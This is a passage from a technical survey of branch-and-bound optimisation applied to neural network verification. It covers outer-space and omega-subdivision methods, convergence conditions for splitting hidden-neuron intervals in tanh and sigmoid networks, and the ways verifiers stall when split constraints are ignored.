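One cut makes the bound exact on both pieces. The second piece contains both the all-zeros and all-ones inputs, so its diameter is 10, the same as the whole box. Halving the range of x₁ instead raises the bound on the lower half from 1.5 to only 1.505. Cutting z₂ at its midpoint, −1/4, gives a bound of 1.875 on the left piece, because the chord is still inexact at z₂ = −1/2.

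This works because z₂ is a linear function of the inputs, so the split constraint z₂ ≤ −1/2 is also linear and the relaxation can include it exactly.

Methods that split computed values in this way are called outer-space or outcome-space methods. *A New Global Optimization Method Based on Simplex Branching* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to quadratic objectives with convex constraints. If the matrix of the objective has r negative eigenvalues, the nonconvex part is a sum of r terms −yᵢ², where each yᵢ is a linear function of x. The method bisects a simplex in the r-dimensional space of the yᵢ and never splits x. For the product pq, r = 1.

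Zhang (2023), in *Outer-space branch-and-bound algorithm for generalized linear multiplicative programs*, minimises a product of powers of positive linear functions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of terms ln s, where s is the value of one of the linear functions. The terms with positive weights are concave and cause the difficulty. For these, the method uses the identity

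ln s = min over t > 0 of (ts − ln t − 1),

in which the minimum is at t = 1/s. It then searches over the reciprocals t and solves a convex problem in x for each chosen t. Apart from the convex terms −ln t, which the relaxation keeps, t enters linearly, so minimising over x gives a concave function of t. On a simplex, a concave function lies above the linear function that agrees with it at the corners, and this provides the lower bound.

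Zhang proves that the error is at most the length of the simplex's longest edge times a sum of terms αⱼ/tⱼ, where αⱼ is the exponent of factor j and tⱼ is the smallest value of that factor's reciprocal on the simplex. Longest-edge bisection therefore makes the bounds converge. The search is exhaustive, but only in a space with one dimension for each positive exponent, regardless of how many variables x has.

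### Choosing intermediate quantities from the expression

Kearfott and colleagues automatically select which quantities to split. They assign a variable to every operation in the formula and mark the operations for which a tight linear relaxation requires a narrow range. They call a set of marked variables complete if every path back from the objective or a constraint either meets a member of the set or passes only through unmarked operations. They then divide the range of each selected quantity into M intervals. With N quantities this gives Mᴺ independent problems, so the amount of work is known before the main computation starts.

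Their example, minimising (x₁x₂ − 1)² with both inputs between −2 and 2, requires splitting only the range of the product x₁x₂. Every point on the curve x₁x₂ = 1 within these bounds gives the minimum value of zero. Splitting the product finds this relation, whereas GlobSol, a solver that covers all minimisers with small boxes in the original variables, processed 50,000 boxes without finishing.

Another of their examples shows that a complete set does not always give convergent bounds. Let

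f = u − w, with u = (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² and w = (x₁² + x₂² − 1)²,

and let both inputs range over [−1, 1]. Kearfott and colleagues state that it is sufficient to split w and to relax the problem in terms of u and w alone. By our calculation, the minimum of f is about −0.518. A relaxation that contains only u and w can combine u = 0 with w = 1, although u is at least 1 at every input where w = 1. The lower bound on the part containing w = 1 is therefore −1, however narrow that part is.

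They also consider splitting x₁² and x₂², but this does not remove the problem, since x₁² can be close to 1 when x₁ is close to either −1 or 1. The smallest interval containing both is [−1, 1], so a linear relaxation can set x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 while treating both squares as 1. This again gives u = 0 and w = 1. The search would also have to separate negative from positive values of x₁ and x₂ to close the gap.

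Narrow ranges for the nonconvex quantities are thus not enough if the original variables also appear elsewhere in the formula. The relaxation must then accurately describe the link between those variables and the split quantities. This link is linear in the product of p and q. It is nonlinear in (x₁x₂ − 1)², but this does not prevent convergence because x₁ and x₂ appear nowhere else.

The approach can reduce the number of quantities to split. On 175 standard test problems, the complete set closest to the objective and constraints had at most four members in 124 cases, while 41 problems had at most four original variables. This set can also be larger than the original set of variables. One example has two inputs and three constraints with different nonconvex functions of x₁, so the approach needs three intermediate quantities even though splitting x₁ alone would be enough. In a preliminary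 run on 84 problems, the median time was 0.3 seconds, but an outdated linear-programming routine failed on 26 of them.

### Cutting at the solution of the relaxation

We required earlier that every cut leave at least a fixed fraction of the edge on each side, because otherwise the parts may stop shrinking. A search that always cuts at ω can converge without this requirement.

For example, we can relax x² on [0, 1] by writing it as 2x² − x², keeping the convex term 2x² and replacing −x² with its chord. On a part [l, 1], the relaxation has its minimum at ω = (l + 1)/4 if that point lies in the part. The table shows the right-hand part after each cut.

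| Part | ω | Lower bound | f(ω) | Gap at ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.2500 | −0.1250 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| [0.2500, 1] | 0.3125 | 0.0547 | 0.0977 | 0.0430 |
| [0.3125, 1] | 0.3281 | 0.0972 | 0.1077 | 0.0105 |
| [0.3281, 1] | 0.3320 | 0.1076 | 0.1102 | 0.0026 |

The parts approach [1/3, 1] and never become shorter than 2/3, so the rule is not exhaustive, yet the gap goes to zero. Each ω becomes the left end of the next part, and the chord is exact at both ends. The left ends keep increasing but cannot pass 1, so the steps between them go to zero and the points ω come arbitrarily close to points where the relaxation is exact. A search for the minimum would discard the second part, because its bound is above f(0) = 0, but the full sequence illustrates how the gap closes.

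The same argument proves convergence for separable functions of many variables. Suppose that no φᵢ has a slope steeper than K, that the relaxation uses their convex envelopes, and that the search always chooses the variable whose term has the largest error at ω and cuts its range at its value in ω. If the search cuts xᵢ infinitely often along a nested sequence, each of these cuts moves one end of the range of xᵢ to ωᵢ. The ends move only inward, within the original range, so the distance d from ωᵢ to the end that moves goes to zero. The envelope is exact at that end and no steeper than K, so the error of the term at ω is at most 2Kd. None of the n terms has a larger error, so the total gap is at most 2nKd, which also goes to zero.

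### Omega-subdivision of simplices

When the parts are simplices, cutting at the solution ω of the relaxation is known as ω-subdivision. The search splits the simplex into up to n + 1 smaller ones, each with ω in place of one corner. The method is classically used to minimise a concave function over a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. The relaxation replaces the function with the linear function that agrees with it at the corners of the simplex, so finding ω takes one linear program.

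Tuy introduced the rule in 1964 for a method that splits cones, and it became known for being faster than bisection. But a corner that is never replaced can keep the simplices from shrinking to a point, and for decades nobody could prove that the method converges. In 1991 Tuy showed that the conical version converges under a nondegeneracy condition, which, roughly speaking, keeps the linear bounds from becoming arbitrarily steep. Jaumard and Meyer, whose proof builds on nondegeneracy, and Locatelli, using a different technique, independently settled the conical case in 1998 and 1999. Locatelli and Raber's *On convergence of the simplicial branch-and-bound algorithm based on omega-subdivisions* (2000) settled the simplicial case.

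Raber (1999) gives the full simplicial proof in *Nonconvex All-Quadratic Global Optimization Problems*. The proof assumes an infinite nested sequence in which every lower bound is more than ε below the best known value, and derives a contradiction.

1. The value f(ω) is at least the best known value, while the relaxed value at ω is more than ε lower. Making ω a corner therefore raises the relaxation at ω by more than ε, and elsewhere in proportion to the weight of the new corner.
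2. From some step on, certain corners never change again, and the simplices shrink to the face spanned by these permanent corners.
3. Each ω is a weighted average of the corners. The total weight Λ of the changing corners goes to zero, so ω approaches the permanent face.
4. Near each later ω there is a feasible point on that face where the relaxed value is lower by about σΛ, for a fixed σ > 0. But ω minimises the relaxation, so Λ must be exactly zero at some step.
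5. At that step, ω lies on the permanent face. If it is not a corner, the split replaces a permanent corner, which is impossible. If it is a corner, the relaxation is exact there, so the lower bound is at least the best known value, contrary to the assumption.

The search therefore stops for every ε > 0. With ε = 0, its lower bounds converge to the minimum and its best points accumulate only at minimisers. Exhaustive subdivision also guarantees that all the points ω accumulate at minimisers. Locatelli and Raber (2000) also proved that the search can end with an exact answer after finitely many steps, provided that f is below the minimum at every corner of the initial simplex and each corner violates at most one constraint.

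Kuno and Ishihama found a shorter argument, which bounds the gap directly. They alter the linear program slightly and use its dual solution at each step to construct a linear function hₖ. We state their argument for minimisation. Along a suitable subsequence of steps, let uₖ be the point where the search splits. These functions have three properties:

- hₖ equals the relaxation at uₖ, and no earlier function in the subsequence is higher there;
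- hₖ₊₁ equals f at uₖ, because uₖ is by then a corner;
- the slopes of all the functions stay below a constant C.

If a later splitting point uⱼ is at distance d from uₖ, the relaxed value at uⱼ is at least hₖ₊₁(uⱼ), which is at least f(uₖ) − Cd. Since f changes by at most Ld between the two points, where L bounds its slope, the gap at uⱼ is at most (C + L)d. The infinitely many splitting points lie in a bounded region, so some of them are arbitrarily close together, and the gap goes to zero along a subsequence.

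Kuno and Ishihama extend this proof to rules that produce fewer pieces, for problems that maximise a strictly convex function or, equivalently, minimise a strictly concave one. One of these rules, ω-bisection, makes only two pieces, using the weights of ω to choose an edge and a point on it. On problems with 150 constraints and 250 variables, half of them nonlinear, it took an average of 89 iterations and 28 seconds, compared with 263 iterations and 64 seconds for ω-subdivision. Each average covers ten problems, and a few hard ones affect it strongly.

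Convergence can fail when the feasible region has curved boundaries. Raber gives an example in the plane where the minimum of −x² − y² under convex constraints is −4, at (2, 0). Along one infinite sequence of simplices, none of which contains that point, f(ω) is always −1 while the lower bounds stay below −9. The gap at ω therefore stays above 8, even though the search solves every relaxation exactly. Step 4 of the proof fails here because it relies on a polytope having finitely many flat faces. The argument for separable functions on boxes does not use the shape of the feasible region, so it still holds with curved convex constraints. For simplices, Raber restores convergence by modifying the rule, and notes that methods combining ω-subdivision with bisection can also be extended to such problems.

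## Whether splitting hidden-neuron intervals satisfies the conditions

Hidden splitting is usually not exhaustive, because some parts can keep their full diameter in the input box however often the search cuts the neurons' intervals. It still converges under two conditions:

- along every nested sequence, each pre-activation interval that affects the output shrinks to zero width;
- the relaxation enforces the network's weighted sums and the split constraints together.

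The gap at ω, the point where the relaxation attains its minimum, then goes to zero, which is enough for convergence even if the parts stay large.

### The error for one hidden layer

Let the network be

f(x) = c + v₁σ(z₁) + … + v_Nσ(z_N), with zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ,

where σ is tanh or the sigmoid. A part consists of the inputs x in X for which every zⱼ lies in its interval [lⱼ, uⱼ], of width rⱼ.

We first need to know how far the activation σ can be from its chord on an interval [l, u] of width r. Let M be the maximum of |σ″|. For tanh, the second derivative is −2t(1 − t²) with t = tanh z. Its absolute value is largest at t = ±1/√3, so M = 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770. The sigmoid equals (1 + tanh(z/2))/2, so its M is one eighth of that, about 0.096.

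Let g be the curve minus the chord, which is zero at both ends of the interval. The function (M/2)(z − l)(u − z) − g(z) is also zero at both ends, and its second derivative, −M − g″, is never positive. It is therefore concave, so it can't be negative between the ends. The same argument applies to −g, which gives

|g(z)| ≤ (M/2)(z − l)(u − z) ≤ Mr²/8.

The curve therefore lies in a band of height Mr²/4 centred on its chord.

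The relaxation replaces each σ(zⱼ) with a variable yⱼ that can take any value in the band at zⱼ. It then minimises c + v₁y₁ + … + v_Ny_N over all x in X, subject to zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ and lⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ uⱼ. This is a linear program. Let β be its minimum and ω the input at which it attains β. Because the program contains the weighted sums exactly, its zⱼ are the true pre-activations at ω. Both yⱼ and σ(zⱼ) lie in the band at this same zⱼ, so they differ by at most Mrⱼ²/4. Adding up the neurons gives

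0 ≤ f(ω) − β ≤ (M/4)(|v₁|r₁² + … + |v_N|r_N²).

The left inequality holds because ω satisfies every split constraint and so belongs to the part. If the margin m is positive, then f(ω) ≥ m, and β is positive once the right-hand side is below m. This argument does not use the diameter of the part.

The estimate also holds for the convex and concave envelopes, which lie inside the band. For the tangents and chords of Zhang and colleagues, the factor 1/4 becomes 1/2, because a tangent at one end of the interval can be Mr²/2 away from the curve at the other end.

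A neuron with vⱼ = 0 adds nothing to the error, so the search never has to split its interval. With a positive margin, the search can also leave an interval unsplit if σ is almost constant there. On [4, 8], for example, tanh rises by less than 0.001, so enclosing it between its two end values gives an error below 0.001.

With one hidden layer, empty parts cause no difficulty either. The split constraints are linear in x, so the program has no solution exactly when the part is empty.

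### A strip as long as the square

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron,

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + tanh(x₁ + x₂), on the square [−1, 1]².

Its minimum is 1 + tanh(−2) ≈ 0.036, at (−1, −1), and the pre-activation x₁ + x₂ ranges over [−2, 2]. Dividing this range into sixteen intervals of width 0.25 limits the error to 0.770 × 0.25²/4 ≈ 0.012. Every lower bound is then at least 0.024, which proves the property.

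The strip where x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 0.25 contains the corners (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its diameter is 2√2 ≈ 2.83, the same as the whole square's. Further cuts make the strip narrower but not shorter, because one of the pieces always contains the diagonal between these corners.

A search that splits only undecided parts needs far fewer than sixteen intervals. The table uses the lines of Zhang and colleagues, with tangents at the midpoints of intervals that do not straddle zero.

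| Interval for x₁ + x₂ | Lower bound on f | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | −0.362 | undecided, split at 0 |
| [0, 2] | 1.000 | discard |
| [−2, 0] | −0.182 | undecided, split at −1 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.145 | discard |
| [−2, −1] | 0.004 | discard |

Two cuts are enough, and two of the three final parts still have the same diameter as the square. With the same lines, halving the longest side of the input box takes five cuts. The difference grows with the number of inputs. For 1 + tanh((x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/50), with every input between −1 and 1, the pre-activation again ranges over [−2, 2], so the table stays the same, but the parts that contain pre-activation 0 now have diameter 20.

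As in the earlier one-input example, splitting would worsen the bound if the verifier ignored the split constraint. The bound for [−1, 0] would then be −0.64 instead of 0.145.

This property is easy in one respect, since interval arithmetic proves it without any cuts: tanh is increasing, so f is at least 1 + tanh(−2). That shortcut fails once two neurons pull in opposite directions. Replacing x with x₁ + x₂ in the earlier worked example gives

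f(x₁, x₂) = tanh(2(x₁ + x₂)) − tanh(x₁ + x₂) + 0.05, on [0, 1]²,

where interval arithmetic gives only −0.914. Suppose the search cuts the second neuron's interval at 1 and then at 0.5, and uses the constraint on x₁ + x₂ to narrow the first neuron's interval too. The lower bounds are then the same as in the one-input search, so two cuts prove the property. The part with x₁ + x₂ between 0.5 and 1 still contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are as far apart as any two points of the square.

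### What the parts shrink to

When every first-layer interval shrinks to zero width, the nested parts shrink to the set of all x in X with W₁x = W₁x̄, where x̄ is any point in all of them. The first layer has the same output everywhere on this set, so f is constant there. The lower bounds converge to that constant, as strong consistency requires for a limit set with more than one point.

This also shows that splitting the first layer is exhaustive when no direction in input space leaves every first-layer pre-activation unchanged, because the limit set is then always a single point. This requires W₁ to have as many independent rows as there are inputs. A network with 784 inputs and 100 first-layer neurons can't satisfy this, and around an interior point of X its limit sets have at least 684 dimensions. The search then works with 100 quantities instead of 784, as in the outer-space methods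 that split the values of linear functions.

If the first layer has more neurons than inputs, hidden splitting may be exhaustive, but it has to shrink more intervals than input splitting does. Whether it is worth using then depends on how much each cut reduces the error.

### Errors in deeper layers

In a deeper network, the relaxation contains the weighted sums, split constraints and bands of every layer. Only the first-layer pre-activations in its solution are guaranteed to equal the true values at ω. From the second layer on, the relaxation computes the weighted sums from relaxed outputs, so errors from earlier layers carry over.

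Let eₖ be the vector of limits on the difference between each relaxed output of layer k and the true output at ω. The weights turn the previous errors into at most |Wₖ|eₖ₋₁, and σ multiplies them by at most its steepest slope L. The bands of layer k then add their own heights:

eₖ = L|Wₖ|eₖ₋₁ + (M/4)rₖ², with e₀ = 0,

where rₖ² contains the squared widths of the intervals in layer k. With K hidden layers and output weights v, the gap at ω is at most |v|e_K. It therefore goes to zero when all the widths do.

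For deeper layers, ω may lie slightly outside the part. The program applies a split constraint to its own second-layer pre-activation, and the true one at ω can differ from it by up to |W₂|e₁. The part may even be empty without the program detecting it. This does no harm in verification, because ω is still an input in X. Hence f(ω) ≥ m, and

β ≥ m − |v|e_K.

Once the intervals of an undetected empty part are narrow enough, its bound is positive and the search discards it like any other part. Certain deletion, which the classical theorem requires for constrained problems, is therefore unnecessary here.

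A verifier can impose the same links through multipliers, as in the Lagrangian dual bounds described earlier, instead of solving the relaxation as one large linear program. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* divides the relaxation into one subproblem per layer, with two copies of each pre-activation and multipliers that penalise any difference between the copies. For ReLU networks, the paper proves that the best choice of multipliers recovers the value of the full program. Standard duality gives the same result for tanh and the sigmoid, because the relaxed sets are convex, closed and bounded. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, use multipliers in GenBaB to impose the split constraints. If a verifier stops improving the multipliers early, it adds another error,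 which must also go to zero for the convergence proof to apply.

### Splitting only the first layer

The search can leave the deeper neurons uncut if it recomputes their intervals on every part. As with input splitting, σ multiplies a width by at most L, so the recomputed widths satisfy

rₖ ≤ L|Wₖ|rₖ₋₁,

so they all go to zero with the first-layer widths.

For example, take two hidden tanh layers in which the absolute weights into each second-layer neuron add up to 2, as do the absolute output weights. First-layer intervals of width 0.25 give second-layer intervals of width at most 0.5. The gap is then at most

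2 × [2 × 0.1925 × 0.25² + 0.1925 × 0.5²] ≈ 0.144.

Halving the first-layer intervals again reduces this limit to 0.036, without a single cut in the second layer.

Even interval arithmetic can supply the bounds, because on a non-empty part with narrow first-layer intervals, the interval for f is also narrow. A linear program then only has to check whether some x in X satisfies the first-layer split constraints. This check is necessary because, in the one-input example, interval arithmetic gives about −0.91 near the combination 2x = 0 and x = 2, which no input satisfies.

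Cutting only deeper layers does not work in general. If the first-layer intervals stay wide, e₁ does not shrink, and the recursion passes this error on to the output. Deeper cuts can still speed up a search that also cuts the first layer, because they directly reduce the errors of later neurons.

### Choosing an interval that matters

The intervals shrink to zero width if the search uses a fair selection rule and, as with the sides of a box, each cut leaves at least a fixed fraction of the interval on either side. A fair rule keeps splitting every interval that matters along any infinite nested sequence.

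The search converges without a separate fairness rule if it always halves the interval that contributes most to the error limit. Unrolling the recursion for eₖ expresses this limit as a sum of terms A·r², one for each neuron, where A is a fixed number that depends on the weights between that neuron and the output. When the search always halves the interval with the largest term, the largest term goes to zero along any infinite nested sequence, as in the argument for separable functions, so the sum does too.

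*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses a similar but finer decomposition for networks with polynomial activations. It splits both the input box and the pre-activation intervals to find all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. Each neuron's lower and upper lines are parallel, so the gap between the network's linear lower and upper bounds is the same at every input. This gap equals the sum of the neurons' gaps, each multiplied by the absolute value of a coefficient computed from the actual slopes and weights. A neuron's gap is at most a constant times the square of its interval width, as it is for tanh, so halving an interval removes about three quarters of that neuron's contribution.

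Albool and Shoukry use this to compare input cuts with hidden-neuron cuts. If one input accounts for a share S of a neuron's interval width, halving that input's range multiplies the neuron's contribution to the error by about (1 − S/2)². In the strip example, each input has a share of one half, so an input cut removes about 44% of the error, compared with 75% for a hidden cut. With 3,000 equal inputs, an input cut removes only about 0.03%. But an input cut acts on every neuron at once, so they expect input cuts to work better in low dimensions and neuron cuts to work better in high dimensions.

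The error formula also gives a limit on the depth of the tree. One example has 100 tanh neurons in one hidden layer, output weights of size 0.1, initial intervals of width 4 and a margin of 0.1. Halving every interval five times reduces the error to at most 0.030, which is below the margin, so a path has at most 500 cuts. These cuts produce 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of intervals, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, but most of them may be empty. If the network has two inputs, the 31 cut points of each neuron correspond to 3,100 lines in the plane, which divide it into at most 4.8 million regions. The linear program can detect that all the other combinations are empty. This geometric limit is much less useful with hundreds of inputs.

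### The step-envelope theorem

A published theorem covers the case in which a verifier divides every neuron's range evenly in advance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, enclose each activation between two step functions. They divide the neuron's reachable range into segments no wider than Δ. On each segment, the lower step is the activation's smallest value and the upper step is its largest, which for tanh and the sigmoid are the values at the segment's two ends.

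For each input, the method carries a lower and an upper value through the network, choosing a segment for each pre-activation. A mixed-integer program, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no choices, searches over the inputs and segments together. It minimises the lower and upper bounds on the difference between the correct class's score and another class's.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

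- the input set is non-empty, closed and bounded;
- each activation has a bounded slope on every bounded interval;
- the segments cover every pre-activation that the lower and upper values can reach.

Let m now be the true minimum of the score difference, which may be negative. The minimised lower bound lies between m − CΔ and m, and the minimised upper bound lies between m and m + CΔ. The constant is

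C = 2 Σₗ Lₗ ∏ᵣ₍ᵣ₎₍>ₗ₎ Lᵣ‖Wᵣ‖,

where the product runs over all layers r after layer l, Lₗ limits the slope in layer l, and ‖Wᵣ‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of Wᵣ. The factor 2 appears because the margin is a difference of two scores.

The proof uses the same kind of recursion as above. If Eₗ is the largest error after layer l, then

Eₗ ≤ Lₗ‖Wₗ‖Eₗ₋₁ + LₗΔ.

With steps, the error that each layer adds is proportional to Δ instead of Δ², because a step is flat while the curve rises across the segment. In the network with two hidden layers above, intervals of width 0.25 in both layers limit the error to 1.5 with steps and 0.072 with bands around the chords. In the one-input worked example, by this estimate, steps need about 160 segments for one neuron and 80 for the other to get the error below the margin of 0.05. With bands, 12 and 6 intervals are enough.

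Li and colleagues conclude that verification must give a definite answer if m is not zero and

Δ < |m|/(2C).

A positive lower bound then proves the property, or a negative upper bound shows that it fails. By their inequalities, Δ < |m|/C is already enough, since each bound is then too close to m to have the opposite sign. A user cannot use either condition to choose Δ in advance, because m is unknown, but a verifier can keep halving Δ until it gets an answer.

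In the first layer, choosing segments is the same as hidden splitting with all the cuts made in advance. In later layers, the lower and upper pre-activations for one input can fall in different segments, so a choice of segments no longer describes a simple part of the input box. With κ segments for each of N neurons, there can be κᴺ combinations. Li and colleagues encode each choice with about log₂ κ binary variables, which makes the program smaller but leaves the number of combinations unchanged.

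The theorem also covers activations that are not smooth. If an activation is continuous and has bounded variation but unbounded slope, such as √max(z, 0), the bounds converge, but the error can shrink only in proportion to √Δ. If the activation has a jump, the bounds remain valid but may not converge. The guarantee also assumes that the program is solved exactly. Li and colleagues target Ising machines, hardware that searches heuristically for good settings of binary variables, and note that the guarantee may not hold when there are heuristic solutions or numerical errors.

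### Can activation splitting be complete?

Ugare and colleagues accept that activation splitting can make an incomplete verifier more precise for tanh and the sigmoid, but they say it "cannot yield complete verification." Whether that is true depends on what "complete" means.

Under their formal definition, a complete verifier must report a property as verified exactly when it holds for every input. They write the property as "at least zero", so the verifier must also verify properties whose minimum is exactly zero. ReLU splitting can meet this standard, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) proves, because a linear program gives the exact minimum once the search has split every undecided neuron.

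Hidden splitting with chords and midpoint tangents never ends on the earlier claim tanh(2x) − tanh(x) ≥ 0, whose minimum is exactly zero. Input splitting doesn't end either, because with one input, cutting x has the same effect as cutting a linked pre-activation interval. Ugare and colleagues are therefore right, under their strict definition, about hidden splitting with these relaxations.

But input splitting fails on the same example. For tanh and the sigmoid, it offers δ-completeness, the guarantee that Anderson and colleagues proved for Charon. Hidden splitting also has this guarantee if it meets the two conditions. Suppose the gap at ω is below δ. If f(ω) ≤ δ, the verifier returns ω. Otherwise, β > f(ω) − δ > 0, so the verifier has proved the property on that part. The search ends because the gap falls below δ on every path.

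| Guarantee | ReLU splitting | Input splitting, tanh or sigmoid | Hidden splitting, tanh or sigmoid, under the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bounds after finitely many cuts | yes | not in general | not in general |
| Proof after finitely many cuts if the margin is positive | yes | yes | yes |
| An answer up to a tolerance δ > 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Proof of every true property, even if the minimum is zero | yes | not in general | not in general |

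The table assumes that arithmetic is exact, that the relaxation is solved exactly for ReLU networks, and that the bounds converge for input splitting. It shows only whether a search ends, so a search marked "yes" can still require an impractically large tree.

Other papers use "complete" more loosely. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) proves that branch-and-bound converges if it splits the widest interval, selects the part with the lowest bound and uses consistent bounds. Li and colleagues call their method "asymptotically complete" and explicitly require a nonzero margin. Both results are about convergence in the limit, so they do not contradict the claim by Ugare and colleagues about exact completeness, unless that claim is read as ruling out a finite proof when the margin is positive.

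Hidden splitting can also find counterexamples. If m is negative and the search always splits the part with the lowest bound, every part it splits has β ≤ m. If the search never ended, it would produce a nested sequence of such parts with the gap going to zero. Once the gap is smaller than |m|, f(ω) is negative, and since ω is in X, it is a true counterexample.

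## How hidden splitting stalls

To save time, a verifier may fail to enforce the weighted sums and split constraints together, or may leave an interval that matters wide. Either omission breaks the conditions for convergence, and the search may stall. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show three ways in which this happens:

f(x) = 0.35 + tanh(2x) − tanh(x), on X = [−1, 1].

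The first neuron has the pre-activation 2x, with interval [−2, 2], and the second has x, with interval [−1, 1]. The derivative of f is zero where tanh²(x) = √5 − 2. The minimum is f ≈ 0.0497, at x ≈ −0.531, so the property f > 0 holds by that margin. With the bounding lines of Zhang and colleagues, halving the input interval proves the property after four cuts. The example and the analysis of its stalls are our own, except where we name a source.

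### Split constraints that never reach the input

Suppose the verifier cuts both pre-activation intervals and draws new lines on each piece, but still minimises the resulting linear function over all of [−1, 1]. The table covers the parts just to the left of x = 0. Its last column shows the bound from the same lines if the verifier applies the split constraints to x.

| Interval for 2x | Interval for x | Bound, constraints ignored | Bound, constraints applied |
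|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] | −0.251 | −0.251 |
| [−2, 0] | [−1, 0] | −0.070 | −0.070 |
| [−1, 0] | [−0.5, 0] | −0.368 | −0.043 |
| [−0.5, 0] | [−0.25, 0] | −0.560 | 0.115 |
| [−0.25, 0] | [−0.125, 0] | −0.626 | 0.227 |
| limit | limit | −0.650 | 0.350 |

On the smallest parts, the lines are almost exact. Both tanh curves have slope 1 at zero, so the linear function approaches 0.35 + 2x − x = 0.35 + x. This is correct near x = 0, but the verifier evaluates it at x = −1, far outside the part, and gets −0.65. If the verifier keeps the best bound from earlier parts, the bound stays at −0.070, which is still too low for a proof.

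In general, as the parts shrink to a point x̄, the linear function approaches the tangent to f at x̄, and the verifier minimises that tangent over the whole input box. At the minimum of f the tangent is flat, so the bound converges to the correct value, 0.0497. The search stalls at x = 0, where f is seven times its minimum but steep. It can therefore run forever on inputs that satisfy the property by a wide margin.

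### Parts that contain no input

Interval arithmetic does use the split constraints, because it bounds each neuron by the values of tanh at the ends of its current interval. This works on parts that contain inputs. For example, if 2x lies in [−1.125, −1] and x in [−0.5625, −0.5], the bound is 0.35 − 0.809 + 0.462 ≈ 0.003, which is enough for a proof.

But interval arithmetic does not use the fact that both neurons receive the same x. Consider the part where 2x lies in [−2, −1.5] and x lies in [0.75, 1]. No input satisfies both conditions, yet the bound is

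0.35 + tanh(−2) − tanh(1) ≈ −1.376.

Further cuts towards 2x = −2 and x = 1 never move the two ends that determine this value, so the bound stays at exactly −1.376. Linear bounds computed without the split constraints are only a little better, converging to about −1.093 on these parts.

If the verifier cuts each of the two intervals into 16 equal pieces, it creates 256 combinations. Only 16 of them contain a whole interval of inputs, 30 contain a single boundary point, and 210 are empty.

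*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in ReLU networks. Its example is f(x) = max(x, 0) − max(x, 0) on [−1, 1], computed by two separate neurons. The function is zero everywhere, so f ≥ 0 is true. Splitting both neurons gives four parts. On the two where the neurons are both active or both inactive, the lower bound is 0. On the two where only one is active, the network reduces to x or −x, and the lower bound is −1. These two parts are essentially empty, but a bounding pass that ignores the split constraints cannot detect that. Both neurons are already split, so the search ends without an answer. A search on a tanh network could always split again, so it would continue indefinitely.

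### An emptiness test is not enough

Xu and colleagues run a linear program on the difficult parts to check whether they are empty. They state in their second theorem that the search is complete if this check finds every empty part in which all neurons are split. In the proof, they assume that the bounding pass gives the exact minimum on the remaining parts, which contain inputs. That is true only if the pass respects the split constraints.

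A small ReLU network shows the gap. Let

f(x) = 0.1 + 2 max(x, 0) − 2 max(x − 0.5, 0), on [−1, 1],

which has the minimum 0.1. Suppose the search splits the first neuron and then the second. On the part with x between 0 and 0.5, the network is exactly 0.1 + 2x, but a pass that minimises over all of [−1, 1] returns −1.9. The part is not empty, so a test for emptiness leaves it undecided. This is the ReLU version of the stall at x = 0. The published algorithm avoids the problem in practice, because its linear program also computes a new bound for each difficult part, and that bound does take the constraints into account.

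The theorem is also limited for tanh networks because it requires a check only on parts that the search can't split any further, and these networks have no such parts. The verifier would have to repeat the check at ever greater depths, or enforce the constraints every time it computes a bound.

### How multipliers enforce the constraints

*Beta-CROWN* builds the split constraints into the bounding pass, using the Lagrangian multipliers introduced earlier for constrained problems. Suppose a part requires a pre-activation z to lie between l and u. The verifier adds

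β₁(l − z) + β₂(z − u), with β₁, β₂ ≥ 0,

to its linear lower bound. Neither term is positive on the part, so the sum remains a valid lower bound there. At inputs that violate a constraint, the corresponding term is positive and raises the function, so those inputs no longer pull the minimum down.

The change to the algorithm is small. As the verifier works backwards from the output, it keeps a coefficient for each pre-activation. At each neuron it has split, it adds β₂ − β₁ to that coefficient before continuing to the previous layer. With all multipliers at zero, this is the ordinary pass of Zhang and colleagues. *Beta-CROWN* describes the method for ReLU, where every cut is at zero. At any other cut point, as with tanh, the terms β₁l and −β₂u are also added to the constant.

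We can apply this to the part of f with 2x in [−0.5, 0] and x in [−0.25, 0]. The lines give f(x) ≥ 0.340 + 0.900x. Adding the constraint x ≥ −0.25 with multiplier β gives

0.340 − 0.25β + (0.900 − β)x,

which has the minimum 0.340 − 0.25β − |0.900 − β| over [−1, 1].

| β | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.560 |
| 0.5 | −0.185 |
| 0.9 | 0.115 |
| 1.5 | −0.635 |

The best multiplier cancels the slope and gives the bound in the last column of the earlier table. Any β between about 0.75 and 0.99 is enough to prove the property on this part. The bound is concave in the multipliers, so gradient ascent can find the best values without getting stuck at a worse local maximum.

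Multipliers also eliminate empty parts. On the part with 2x ≤ −1.5 and x ≥ 0.75, we give the first constraint the multiplier β and the second 2β. The added terms are

β(2x + 1.5) + 2β(0.75 − x) = 3β,

which no longer depend on x. Even the crude interval bound then becomes −1.376 + 3β. With β = 0.5 it is 0.124, so the verifier discards the part, and larger multipliers would raise it without limit. *Beta-CROWN* uses this effect to detect contradictory ReLU splits, much as Dür uses the dual optimal value to detect infeasible parts in general optimisation problems.

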